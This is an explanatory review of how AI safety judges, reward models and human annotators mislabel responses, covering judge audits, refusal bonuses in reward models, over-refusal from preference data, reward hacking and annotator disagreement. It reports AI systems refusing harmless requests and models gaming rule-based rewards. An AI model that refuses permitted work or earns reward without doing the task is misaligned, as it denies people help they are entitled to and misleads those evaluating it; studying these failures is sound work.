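A prompted judge showed a similar tendency in a different task. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants that handle office emails become less safe when they store information from earlier messages, for example by revealing one patient's details to another. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the responses, and humans checked 855 pairs, each with one response written with memory and one without.

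Among the responses written with memory, the judge flagged as unsafe 112 of the 678 that the human check found safe, and missed 2 of the 177 unsafe ones. Only 61% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct. It confused mentioning personal information with leaking it. In one case, the judge called it a breach of confidentiality when the assistant used a student's own records to answer his question about his graduation.

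Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted all 159 disagreements between the judge and the human labels by cause. The judge treated normal office procedure as a violation in 78 cases (49%), reported information that was not in the response in 31 (19%), and mistook a person's own data for someone else's in 26 (16%). Most of the rest were disagreements about the type of violation, not about whether the response was safe.

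The judge also wrongly flagged safe responses more often when they were written with memory (16.5%) than without it (4.5%, or 35 of 772). The study counts a violation as caused by memory when the response with memory is unsafe, the one without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. Human reviewers confirmed only half of the violations that the automated procedure attributed to memory (81 of 161).

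Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their violation rates are upper bounds, but argue that the judge's errors cannot explain why the rates rose as memories accumulated, because none of the causes of those errors depends on the amount of memory. They may be too confident. In their example of an invented leak, the judge accused the assistant of revealing a patient's details that appeared only in the retrieved memory, which the judge could also see. More stored material could cause more of these errors. A separate matrix for each amount of memory would show whether it does, but the audit combines them.

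### Violations in calm language

Other judges mostly err by missing violations. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions to four chatbots to test whether their answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two annotators, who had also written the questions, labelled the answers "aligned", "partially aligned", "misaligned" or "not applicable". Four language models, including Fanar, a model from Qatar, then judged answers from the clear-cut categories as aligned or misaligned.

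The researchers tried a brief prompt, a prompt that named human-rights principles, and the second prompt with four examples added. The results for the second prompt appear below with those of the two audits above. "Safe" includes aligned answers, and "unsafe" includes misaligned ones.

| Grader and task | Safe items flagged | Unsafe items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, spoken requests | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
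| Claude Sonnet 3.5, emails with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, human rights | 252 of 2,258 (11.2%) | 112 of 1,098 (10.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, human rights | 195 of 2,258 (8.6%) | 198 of 1,098 (18.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, human rights | 153 of 2,258 (6.8%) | 229 of 1,098 (20.9%) |
| Fanar, human rights | 16 of 1,809 (0.9%) | 318 of 428 (74.3%) |

Percentages matter more than counts here because there are about twice as many aligned answers as misaligned ones. Raad and colleagues compare counts, and describe GPT-4o-mini as the exception that raises more false alarms than it misses violations. But the share of aligned answers it flags is nearly equal to the share of misaligned answers it misses. Raad and colleagues also write that Gemini's misses outnumber its false alarms under every prompt, but with the brief prompt it had 224 false alarms and 189 misses. Even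 with that prompt, it missed 17.2% of the misaligned answers and flagged 9.9% of the aligned ones.

The misaligned answers in this dataset usually justify violating a right in terms of efficiency, science or risk, and rarely reject the right openly. When asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments, ChatGPT said yes, citing personal autonomy. The annotators labelled this answer misaligned because a prisoner's consent does not make such experiments lawful under human-rights law.

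Reliance on surface features could explain both kinds of error. A judge might flag a harmless response because its topic is dangerous, or accept a harmful conclusion because it is written in neutral language. But the audits used different judges, prompts and definitions of harm, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the cause.

Fanar's built-in safety filter often blocked it from judging an answer, and the researchers left those answers out of the matrix. With the second prompt, Fanar judged 80% of the aligned answers but only 39% of the misaligned ones, so its miss rate covers only the misaligned answers that passed the filter. A developer who recorded a missing verdict as "no violation found" would be mistaking the judge's refusal for evidence that the answer was harmless.

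Raad and colleagues also gave the judges 711 partially aligned answers, for which neither available label was fully correct. With the second prompt, GPT-4o-mini called 62.3% of them misaligned, while Fanar called 90.8% aligned. Adding examples to the prompt moved Fanar's cut-off considerably, reducing the share it called aligned to about 76%, but the order of the four judges from strictest to most lenient stayed the same. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that a judge's strictness belongs to the model and does not depend on the wording of the prompt.

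### Separate questions about safety

When a judge gives a single verdict, it can be unclear which question it answered. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (May 2026) asked six language models six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, gave warnings, and took account of the user's culture. The responses were to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

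The study has no human labels, so it measures whether judges agree and not whether they are right. These are the results for English, with agreement averaged over pairs of judges and Krippendorff's alpha:

| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
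| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

For violent and criminal requests, the judges agreed more about whether a response refused than about whether it was safe. Judges can usually see a refusal in the text, but to decide whether a response is safe they also need a standard for what counts as safe.

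The judges' standards differed most for advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice responses unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. If five of six judges always agreed and the sixth always disagreed with them, average pairwise agreement would be 67%. One strict judge can therefore account for much of the low 73.8% average, but an average over all pairs does not identify that judge.

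Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge agreed with itself when they translated a response into five other languages. For the safety of advice, the judge Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.67% of the time, yet its alpha was only 0.09. Alpha is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The observed disagreement is 1.33%, so an alpha of 0.09 implies that about 1.46% disagreement was expected by chance. Expected disagreement is this low only if a judge gives nearly every response the same verdict. Command-A must have used its rarer verdict for about 0.7% of responses. With so few of these verdicts, the high agreement is weak evidence that Command-A could recognise an unsafe response in several languages, and the low alpha does not show that it couldn't.

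Other errors involved confusion between the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi translation of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked them too. In several other cases, its comments on helpfulness or warnings described a safety problem, but it still rated the response safe. A matrix of its safety verdicts would count these cases as misses, although the model had recorded the problem under a different label.

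The published table of agreement between judges also seems to contain a copying error, because the French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria. The English figures are not affected.

### Borderline cases and plain errors

An automated judge sometimes disagrees with human annotators without being clearly wrong. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that process images, video and sound as well as text. Five language models voted on whether each tested model had understood its input, refused, or produced harmful content. On 500 responses, their majority vote agreed with that of three trained annotators 94.2% of the time for understanding, 92.8% for refusal and 89.6% for harm.

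Harm was again harder to grade than refusal, but the panel raised about as many false alarms as it missed harmful responses, unlike in the tests with spoken requests and emails. Its precision on harm was 87%, and based on the published F1, it found about 89% of the responses that the annotators considered harmful.

Pan and colleagues examined 39 disagreements about harm. They attributed 24 (61.5%) to borderline severity, 10 (25.6%) to cultural context and 5 (12.8%) to plain error by the judges. An agreement rate of 89.6% would mean 52 disagreements, and the paper does not account for the other 13.

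The result differs sharply from the test with spoken requests, where all 43 false alarms had the same cause. But borderline disagreements could still be systematic. If the judges consistently required more serious harm than the annotators did, every resulting disagreement would look borderline. The direction of the disagreements would help distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, but the published breakdown does not give it.

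### Applying a matrix to new models and data

Developers often validate a judge once and then use it on other models and datasets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether this is justified, using 6,642 human labels of four language models' responses to harmful requests. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid annotators to label the other 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

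The annotators used a five-level scale that again separates refusal from compliance. Level 1 is an explicit refusal and level 2 is an indirect one, such as a *deflection*, which changes the subject. Levels 3 to 5 range from partial to full compliance and count as harmful. Levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart because an indirect refusal may give "incomplete information" and partial compliance may give "incomplete instructions".

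The annotators saw only responses that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged as harmful. They considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The percentages are swapped in the paper, but the counts fit its statement that the labels become less frequent from level 1 to level 5. Most of the judge's "harmful" verdicts in the sample were therefore false alarms. The sample cannot show how much harmful content the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed.

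The researchers then tested four other graders, including Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and it varied with the model that wrote the response, how the request was presented and the kind of harm. The earlier validations had reported high agreement with people, but they were a poor guide to accuracy in these conditions.

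"Slightly better than a coin toss" understates the other graders' accuracy on ordinary responses, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the test and automated graders tend to make the same mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 10% of all harmless responses but 50% of those that StrongREJECT wrongly flags, this test would measure the 50%. That rate is relevant to someone reviewing StrongREJECT's alarms.

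The audits described earlier also suggest that error rates vary between datasets. The precision and error counts that Al-Tawaha and colleagues report imply that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a false-alarm rate of 29% on synthetic emails to a university registrar, 17% on synthetic emails to a medical practice and 1% on real emails from the energy company Enron. The combined rate of 16.5% would be much too low for the registrar emails and much too high for the Enron emails.

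The grader of spoken requests varied at least as much. It flagged 13.7% of safe responses in the validation sample, but Lin and colleagues report that it flagged only 0.58% of all responses on one set of 520 harmful requests to a single audio model. That would be practically impossible if it wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe responses here too, so any correction based on the validation matrix would be wrong for this set.

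Precision can change with the share of unsafe responses, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. In the sample of 500, 37% of the responses were unsafe, and 81% of the grader's "unsafe" verdicts were correct. If only 5% of the responses were unsafe and the error rates were the same, 27% of its "unsafe" verdicts would be correct.

Some judges are more consistent than others across the models they grade. In the human-rights study, using the second prompt, GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1 (an average that gives more weight to the more common label) stayed between 0.884 and 0.906 across the four chatbots that wrote the answers, while Fanar's ranged from 0.715 to 0.910. GPT-4o-mini's result shows that a judge can stay accurate when other models answer the same questions, but it doesn't show whether this holds for new questions or a different definition of harm. All the judges in these studies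 predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so the error rates may not apply to a newer judge even on the same data.

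## How do confused labels distort a reward model?

A reward model outputs only scores, so confused training labels make it score some kinds of response too high or too low. Evaluators must turn those scores into decisions before they can build a confusion matrix.

### Turning scores into a table

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the *Bradley–Terry model*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it as

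P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

Only the difference between the scores matters because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant could differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 may therefore be high for one prompt and low for another, and a rule such as "above zero means safe" has no basis in the training.

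Comparing two responses to the same prompt does have a basis. An analyst can collect harmful and harmless prompts, write or generate a refusal and a compliant response to each, and count which one scores higher:

| | Refusal scores higher | Compliance scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | Correct | Rewards harmful help |
| **Harmless prompt** | Rewards over-refusal | Correct |

The two rows need separate percentages. If half the prompts are harmful, a reward model that always prefers refusals and one that always prefers compliance both have an overall accuracy of 50%.

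Some benchmarks have the data for both rows. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses the benchmark MRewardBench, which has one subset of prompts a model should refuse and another of prompts it should answer. Both subsets take their names from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe prompts because they resemble unsafe ones. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes the benchmark RewardBench as a way to reveal over-refusal.

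However, the instructions for such a test can make it too easy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the rubric for the first subset states that the prompts are unsafe and require a refusal, and the rubric for the second states that they are safe and require an answer. The judge then only has to recognise a refusal. During training, a reward model also has to work out whether the prompt is harmful, which is where over-refusal usually starts.

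*RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, discards every safety item in which any response contains a standard refusal phrase such as "I cannot help with that". A high safety score on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model prefers refusals.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators compare a refusal with a compliant response for each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They correctly prefer the refusal for 95 of the harmful prompts, but wrongly prefer it for 30 of the harmless ones. Their error rate is 17.5% overall, but 5% on harmful prompts and 30% on harmless ones.

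A very crude reward model might detect only whether a response refuses. All it can learn is a single bonus, b, for refusing. The annotators chose the refusal 125 times out of 200, or 62.5% of the time, and training sets σ(b) to match:

b = ln(0.625 / 0.375) = 0.51

The bonus applies to every prompt, so the refusal scores higher on all 100 harmless prompts, even though the annotators preferred compliance on 70 of them. If the annotators had instead made errors on 17.5% of each kind of prompt, the errors would have cancelled out. The annotators would have chosen the refusal in exactly half of the pairs, and the bonus would have been zero.

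A better reward model can also detect whether the prompt is harmful, and it learns a separate bonus for refusing each kind of prompt, ln(0.95 / 0.05) = +2.94 for harmful prompts and ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85 for harmless ones. Both signs are right, so the model correctly prefers refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the table of decisions shows no errors. The annotators' bias appears only in the margins, which would have been +1.55 and −1.55 if the errors had been spread evenly. Other features can more easily overturn a narrow margin. If the model also gave one point for politeness, a polite refusal would beat a blunt answer to a harmless question when the margin is 0.85, but not when it is 1.55. An analyst should therefore record the score differences as well as the counts.

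Real reward models probably fall between these two. Suppose a model cannot detect harm but can detect suspicious wording, which appears in all the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones (such as the question about killing a Python process). The annotators chose the refusal for 95 + 15 = 110 of the 150 suspicious prompts, so the bonus is ln(110 / 40) = 1.01.

| What the reward model detects | Annotator errors on harmful and harmless prompts | Bonus on harmful prompts | Bonus on harmless prompts |
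|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5%, 30% | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| Refusal | 17.5%, 17.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal and harm | 5%, 30% | +2.94 | −0.85 |
| Refusal and harm | 17.5%, 17.5% | +1.55 | −1.55 |
| Refusal and suspicious wording | 5%, 30% | +1.01 | +1.01 if suspicious, −0.85 if not |

Perfect labels would not have solved the problem in the last row, because the refusal would still have been right for 100 of the 150 suspicious prompts, giving it a bonus of ln(100 / 50) = 0.69. The refusal wins on every harmful prompt and half of the harmless ones with or without the annotators' mistakes, so the table cannot show whether the labels or the model's limits are responsible. Retraining on corrected labels could show this, because the bonus would fall from 1.01 to 0.69.

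The mix of prompts can have the same effect as biased annotators. If 70% of the prompts were harmful, the crude model would learn a bonus of ln(70 / 30) = 0.85 for refusing, even if every label were correct.

### From a small bonus to many refusals

Training a language model on a reward model's scores can turn a small bonus for refusing into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually train the language model to score highly while staying close to the original model, and a number β sets how strongly they penalise departures from the original. At the theoretical optimum, a refusal bonus of b multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(b/β), compared with the same training without the bonus.

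With b = 0.51 and β = 0.1, the odds of refusing a harmless prompt rise by a factor of about 165, so a model that used to refuse 1% of harmless prompts would refuse 63%. Real training usually stops before the optimum, and a larger β would reduce the effect, so this is only a rough guide to its direction and possible scale.

### Preference data that mixes two goals

Annotators who make no mistakes can also teach a reward model to favour refusals if their instructions leave out helpfulness. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has one part for each goal. In the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses, then picked the more harmful of two responses based only on harm. By that standard, a nonsensical reply is as good as a thoughtful refusal.

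Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful:

| Type of preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question | 44.5% |
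| Harmful: answers the harmful request or disparages a minority, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

About four in five of the harmless preferred conversations were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to value useless replies. Valuing them is partly appropriate when the request is for help with a crime, but some of the crowdworkers' prompts were innocuous, such as a question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

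Chehbouni and colleagues also object that when both responses are harmful, calling the preferred one "harmless" creates an illusion of choice. This is less of a problem for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the pair only teaches it that one response is better than the other, which may be true. It becomes a problem when someone treats the preferred response as good in its own right. Zhu and colleagues did this by converting the pairs into "harmless" and "harmful" labels, and the resulting matrix had two nearly identical rows. It also happens when developers first train a language model to imitate the preferred responses, since 43.7% of those in the harmless part are harmful.

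The two parts of the dataset also differ in subject matter. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, and "American", "old" and "young" more often in the helpful part. A reward model could rely on these words, as the model in the worked example relied on suspicious wording, and favour refusals whenever a prompt mentions a particular religion.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They chose older models because these had not had extensive safety training. They report that training on the dataset can make models refuse harmless prompts more often for some demographic groups than for others.

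Only the training data changed, so this is causal evidence that the dataset affects refusals. It cannot show which feature of the dataset is responsible, because removing a prompt also removes its responses and their labels. The shares in the table are weaker evidence because they only describe what the crowdworkers preferred, and nobody has shown how many refusals, if any, the 44.5% of unhelpful winners cause.

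BeaverTails ranks responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Safe RLHF training method is based on this separation. A needless refusal can then receive a good harm score from the cost model and a low helpfulness score from the reward model, and the developer decides how to weigh them. With a single preference label, whoever compared the responses makes that decision, and the label doesn't record it. Separate labels can still be wrong about harm, but they keep a judgement about harm from being recorded as one about helpfulness.

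### Building pairs for both rows

Developers can also generate responses so that each pair has a known answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a language model, describes preference pairs of two kinds:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Safe answer | Over-refusal |

NVIDIA got the unsafe responses by adding jailbreak templates to harmful prompts, or by giving a model the unmodified prompts and using a moderation classifier to find harmful outputs. It got the over-refusals by adding templates with instructions to refuse. Five open models generated the candidates, and after filtering, NVIDIA randomly picked one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt.

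These pairs cover both rows of the refusal table. If the safe responses to harmful prompts are refusals and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, favouring refusals regardless of the prompt does not help a reward model fit the pairs, so it has to learn something about the prompt.

The labels now depend on earlier classifications instead of an annotator's comparison. If a harmless prompt is wrongly listed as harmful, a refusal may be labelled as the chosen response and a useful answer as the rejected one. The moderation classifier's confusions can also enter the data, including any tendency to treat refusals as harmless. Because the over-refusals come from templates, the reward model may learn to recognise the templates' style but still favour needless refusals that are worded differently.

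NVIDIA used the pairs, along with general preference data, to train a language model that reasons about two responses, scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and adds a score that ranks the two. So although safety and helpfulness are separate when the pairs are built, the model scores both on the same scale. The reward model improved on several benchmarks during training, but this isn't evidence that the safety pairs reduced over-refusal. Testing that would require comparing it with the same model trained without those pairs.

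*WildReward* (2026) builds reward data from real conversations by treating the user's next message as feedback, but a user whose harmful request was refused may well complain even though the refusal was correct. A judge therefore checks whether the model refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful, to separate correct refusals from false ones. However, the check looks for explicit refusals, so a deflection can count as an answer, and it puts answers to harmful and harmless requests in the same class.

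Another approach is to use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), the final answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 minus the highest harm score from OpenAI's moderation system. A refusal and a useful safe answer would both earn close to 1, so this reward alone does not train a model to be useful. Harmless prompts therefore have a separate helpfulness reward, which is the average of scores from a reward model and a judge.

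Separate rewards can still interfere with each other because they train the same model. Kim and Kumar added a second reward on harmful prompts for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning before the answer. In an early version of the method, this also made the model's reasoning more harmful and its answers less helpful on harmless prompts.

### Rewards that favour refusal by design

A reward that doesn't come from annotators can still favour refusals. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One hand-written reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer.

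A larger model then judged how often the trained models were *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task properly. The results for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters were:

| Reward | Model size | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours refusal | 2 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 5.5 |
| Favours refusal | 4 billion | 33.2% | 39.3% | 6.1 |
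| Checks the answer | 2 billion | 25.5% | 30.6% | 5.1 |
| Checks the answer | 4 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% | 3.3 |

Changing the reward lowered the rate by about 17 points on clear cases at both sizes. This is causal evidence that reward design matters, because the models started from the same point. The Qwen Team's experiment with rewarding every "safe" verdict also provides causal evidence.

The effect of ambiguity is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues argue that the first reward's tendency to encourage refusal is most harmful where the line between safe and risky is unclear. But for the smaller model, ambiguity raised the rate by almost as much under the second reward. Ambiguous cases also differ from clear ones in content, and the judge's verdicts on them are probably the least reliable. The rate includes failures other than over-refusal, such as inventing details of an image.

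A larger model reduced the problem without removing it. With the reward that favours refusal, reward hacking on clear cases fell to 18.3% at 32 billion parameters, but the judge still rated 54.9% of the model's responses as worse than its responses before reinforcement learning.

### Tracing a preference to its causes

An ordinary preference label doesn't record why one response won, so an auditor who finds a refusal bonus cannot easily trace it to particular mistakes. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, store the intermediate steps:

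1. A language model records the topic of the prompt and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for actionable steps and whether the response refuses.
2. Eight fixed rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response.
3. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response wins. From best to worst, they are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

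An auditor can recompute every label from these records without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 465 pairs in their dataset. They also proved that no combination of attributes can trigger two rules with conflicting verdicts. They found that 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations trigger no rule, so the method gives no preference in those cases.

Recomputing a label doesn't show that the attributes were right, so six people annotated 200 prompts to check them. The language model wrongly recorded a request for actionable steps 43 times and never missed one (McNemar's statistic = 43).

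Suppose a student asks about the history of a poison, but not how to make it. Under the rules, a refusal is unjustified and an informative answer is helpful, so the answer is preferred. If the language model wrongly records that the student asked for instructions, this one wrong attribute reverses the preference, because the refusal now counts as justified and the answer as harmful compliance.

Another confusion has the opposite effect. The language model recorded an educational purpose 36 times when the annotators saw none, and only once missed a purpose they did see. On a sensitive topic, this error can create a preference for answering where the rules would otherwise have given no preference. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often either error changed a final label. They also did not validate the response attributes, including whether a response refuses.

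The records also show a confusion in the rules. If a prompt asks for steps on a sensitive topic, any informative response that doesn't refuse counts as harmful compliance. This includes safe alternatives, such as advice on handling a chemical safely in reply to a request for a dangerous recipe. An auditor with only ordinary preference labels would have to infer this confusion from many examples.

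Finally, Lyu and Rahmani tested what happens when the labels change but the responses don't. They had the same language model judge the responses directly, without storing attributes. On 443 pairs, its preferences reversed 93 of the rule-based labels (21%). They then trained a language model on each set of labels, with five runs per set:

| Training labels | Refusal of harmless prompts | Refusal of toxic prompts |
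|---|---|---|
| Rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The rule-based labels lowered refusal of harmless prompts by 5.1 points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), while the difference for toxic prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. Only the labels differed, so they caused this drop. The experiment is close to the one the worked example calls for, but the language model was trained directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

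The interval reflects only the variation between training runs, not the choice of pairs, which the rule-based method selected. The researchers designed the comparison after seeing their main results, and they detected refusals by matching set patterns in the first 400 characters of each response. They did not check either set of preference labels against human judgement, so the five-point gap measures how much the choice of labels matters and cannot be attributed to errors by the judge.

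## What does a confusion mean when the labels encode value judgements?

An off-diagonal cell counts the items on which a grader's label differs from the reference label, but it doesn't record why they differ. If an annotator labels a deflection "unsafe" and the reference label is "safe", there are at least three possible causes:

- A *slip*. The annotator misread the response or the task, and would change the label after someone pointed this out.
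- An *unclear rule*. The instructions don't cover deflections, so the annotator had to guess, and a clearer instruction would settle the matter.
- A *different standard*. The annotator understands the task and believes that changing the subject is not a safe reply to, say, a racist remark.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They warn that policy ambiguity is often hard to separate from value pluralism, because whoever clarifies a rule has to decide whose standard it should follow. One of their examples is a policy that asks a model to encourage freedom and equality, which nobody can make precise without choosing between rival ideas of each.

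*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A better definition helps with vagueness but doesn't reveal the intent behind an ambiguous message.

### How the majority decides who is wrong

Suppose ten annotators label 100 refusals, 100 deflections and 100 harmful answers. All ten call the refusals safe and the harmful answers unsafe. Seven consider every deflection safe, the other three consider every deflection unsafe, and nobody picks a label by mistake.

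The Dawid–Skene model, which assumes one true label per item, treats the deflections as safe because only three annotators then look unreliable instead of seven. The three strict annotators appear to mislabel 100 of the 200 safe items. If three annotators were lenient and seven strict, the result would reverse:

| Annotators | Inferred label for deflections | Lenient annotators' errors | Strict annotators' errors |
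|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lenient, three strict | Safe | None | 50% of safe items |
| Three lenient, seven strict | Unsafe | 50% of unsafe items | None |

The strict view is the same in both rows, but it counts as an error in the first and as the truth in the second because more people hold it in the second. A simple majority vote would give the same two results.

The individual votes rule out independent slips. The three strict annotators all flagged the same 100 of the 200 safe items as unsafe, and they never split. If each had mislabelled a random half, all three would have flagged the same item in only about 25 cases, and they would have split on about 150. The votes could still come from an unclear rule, a different standard, or a shared misreading of the instructions.

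### Inferring an annotator's rules

One could ask annotators to explain their labels. Oesterling and colleagues object that this is expensive, and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Language models' explanations are also unreliable. The researchers instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using what they call an *annotator policy model*:

1. A language model lists the words and phrases in a dataset that are relevant to safety. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts for BeaverTails.
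2. A second model marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The concepts describe what the text contains, such as weaponry, and not whether it is harmful.
3. For each annotator, an algorithm learns a simple model that predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts.

The simple model is either a weighted sum of concepts or a list of rules. In the weighted sum, a concept can only add to the evidence that a text is unsafe. In the list of rules, one matching rule is enough to label a text unsafe. GPT-4o's rules for BeaverTails included "weaponry" alone and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods". An analyst can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them has.

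Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. They gave these models no safety policy, only a request to classify each text as safe or unsafe. Any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails sample, and without a policy there was no written rule that either could have broken. The policy models reproduced the five annotators' labels this well:

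| Measure | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weighted sum | 73–82% | 74–79% |
| Accuracy of the rule list | 71–83% | 76–80% |
| Share of "unsafe" labels that the rule list reproduced | 47–78% | 48–62% |

The accuracy of over 80% given in the paper's abstract applies only to the better results on BeaverTails. The last row matters more to anyone who wants to read the rules as a description of an annotator's standard. Depending on the annotator and dataset, the rules failed to account for 22% to 53% of the texts that the annotator had called unsafe.

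In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The comparison recovered this difference, since the rules found only in the first run were about drugs and those found only in the second were about weapons.

They also had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had identified as making them unsafe, then asked the annotators to label the edited texts. Many labels changed to "safe", and the policy models' labels matched the annotators' on most of the edited texts. However, some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, which may change a label even if the policy model had identified the wrong concepts.

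These tests are good evidence that the method can find a large, simple difference in standards. They are weaker evidence about how well it works on human annotators, because none of the tests included a person whose rules the researchers already knew.

### Disputed deflections in DICES

The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. The 123 US annotators, who differed in age and ethnic group, judged the chatbot's last response in every conversation. Trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for such work, provided a reference label for each response.

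Oesterling and colleagues learned one list of rules from each annotator's labels and another from the experts' labels. They then looked for rules that an annotator had and the experts lacked, and found three patterns:

- Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely.
- Others flagged deflections, in which the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
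- Others flagged follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding, because the task was to judge only the response. They attribute the other two to unclear rules. The experts had labelled the example responses safe, but the policy didn't specify whether a deflection or a follow-up question was good enough, and the researchers think the annotators' view had some merit.

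The labels alone don't show that the first group misunderstood the task. The chatbot's replies were often friendly and non-committal, so an annotator who objects to any friendly reply to a racist remark will flag many of the same conversations as one who is judging the remark. Conversations in which the chatbot firmly rejected the remark would help to distinguish the two annotators, because only the one judging the remark would still object. The 123 annotators also include 19 whom DICES flags for possible carelessness, for example because they rated conversations unusually fast or gave the same answer every time.

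Reference labels may contain the same confusion between user and model. In an appendix, Oesterling and colleagues list two responses from WildGuardMix that clearly refuse a request but have the reference label "unsafe". *When Refusal Looks Safe* found no refusals labelled harmful among that dataset's responses to harmful prompts, so these two labels may describe the prompts rather than the responses.

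The researchers also compared demographic groups, using the majority label within each group. Millennials had a rule that the older group lacked. It applied to a conversation in which a user claimed the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. College-educated annotators had a rule that flagged a reply suggesting tea for a cough, which one could read as medical advice. That rule also requires that the chatbot refused to comply, which doesn't fit a reply that suggests tea, so the concept labels may be wrong here.

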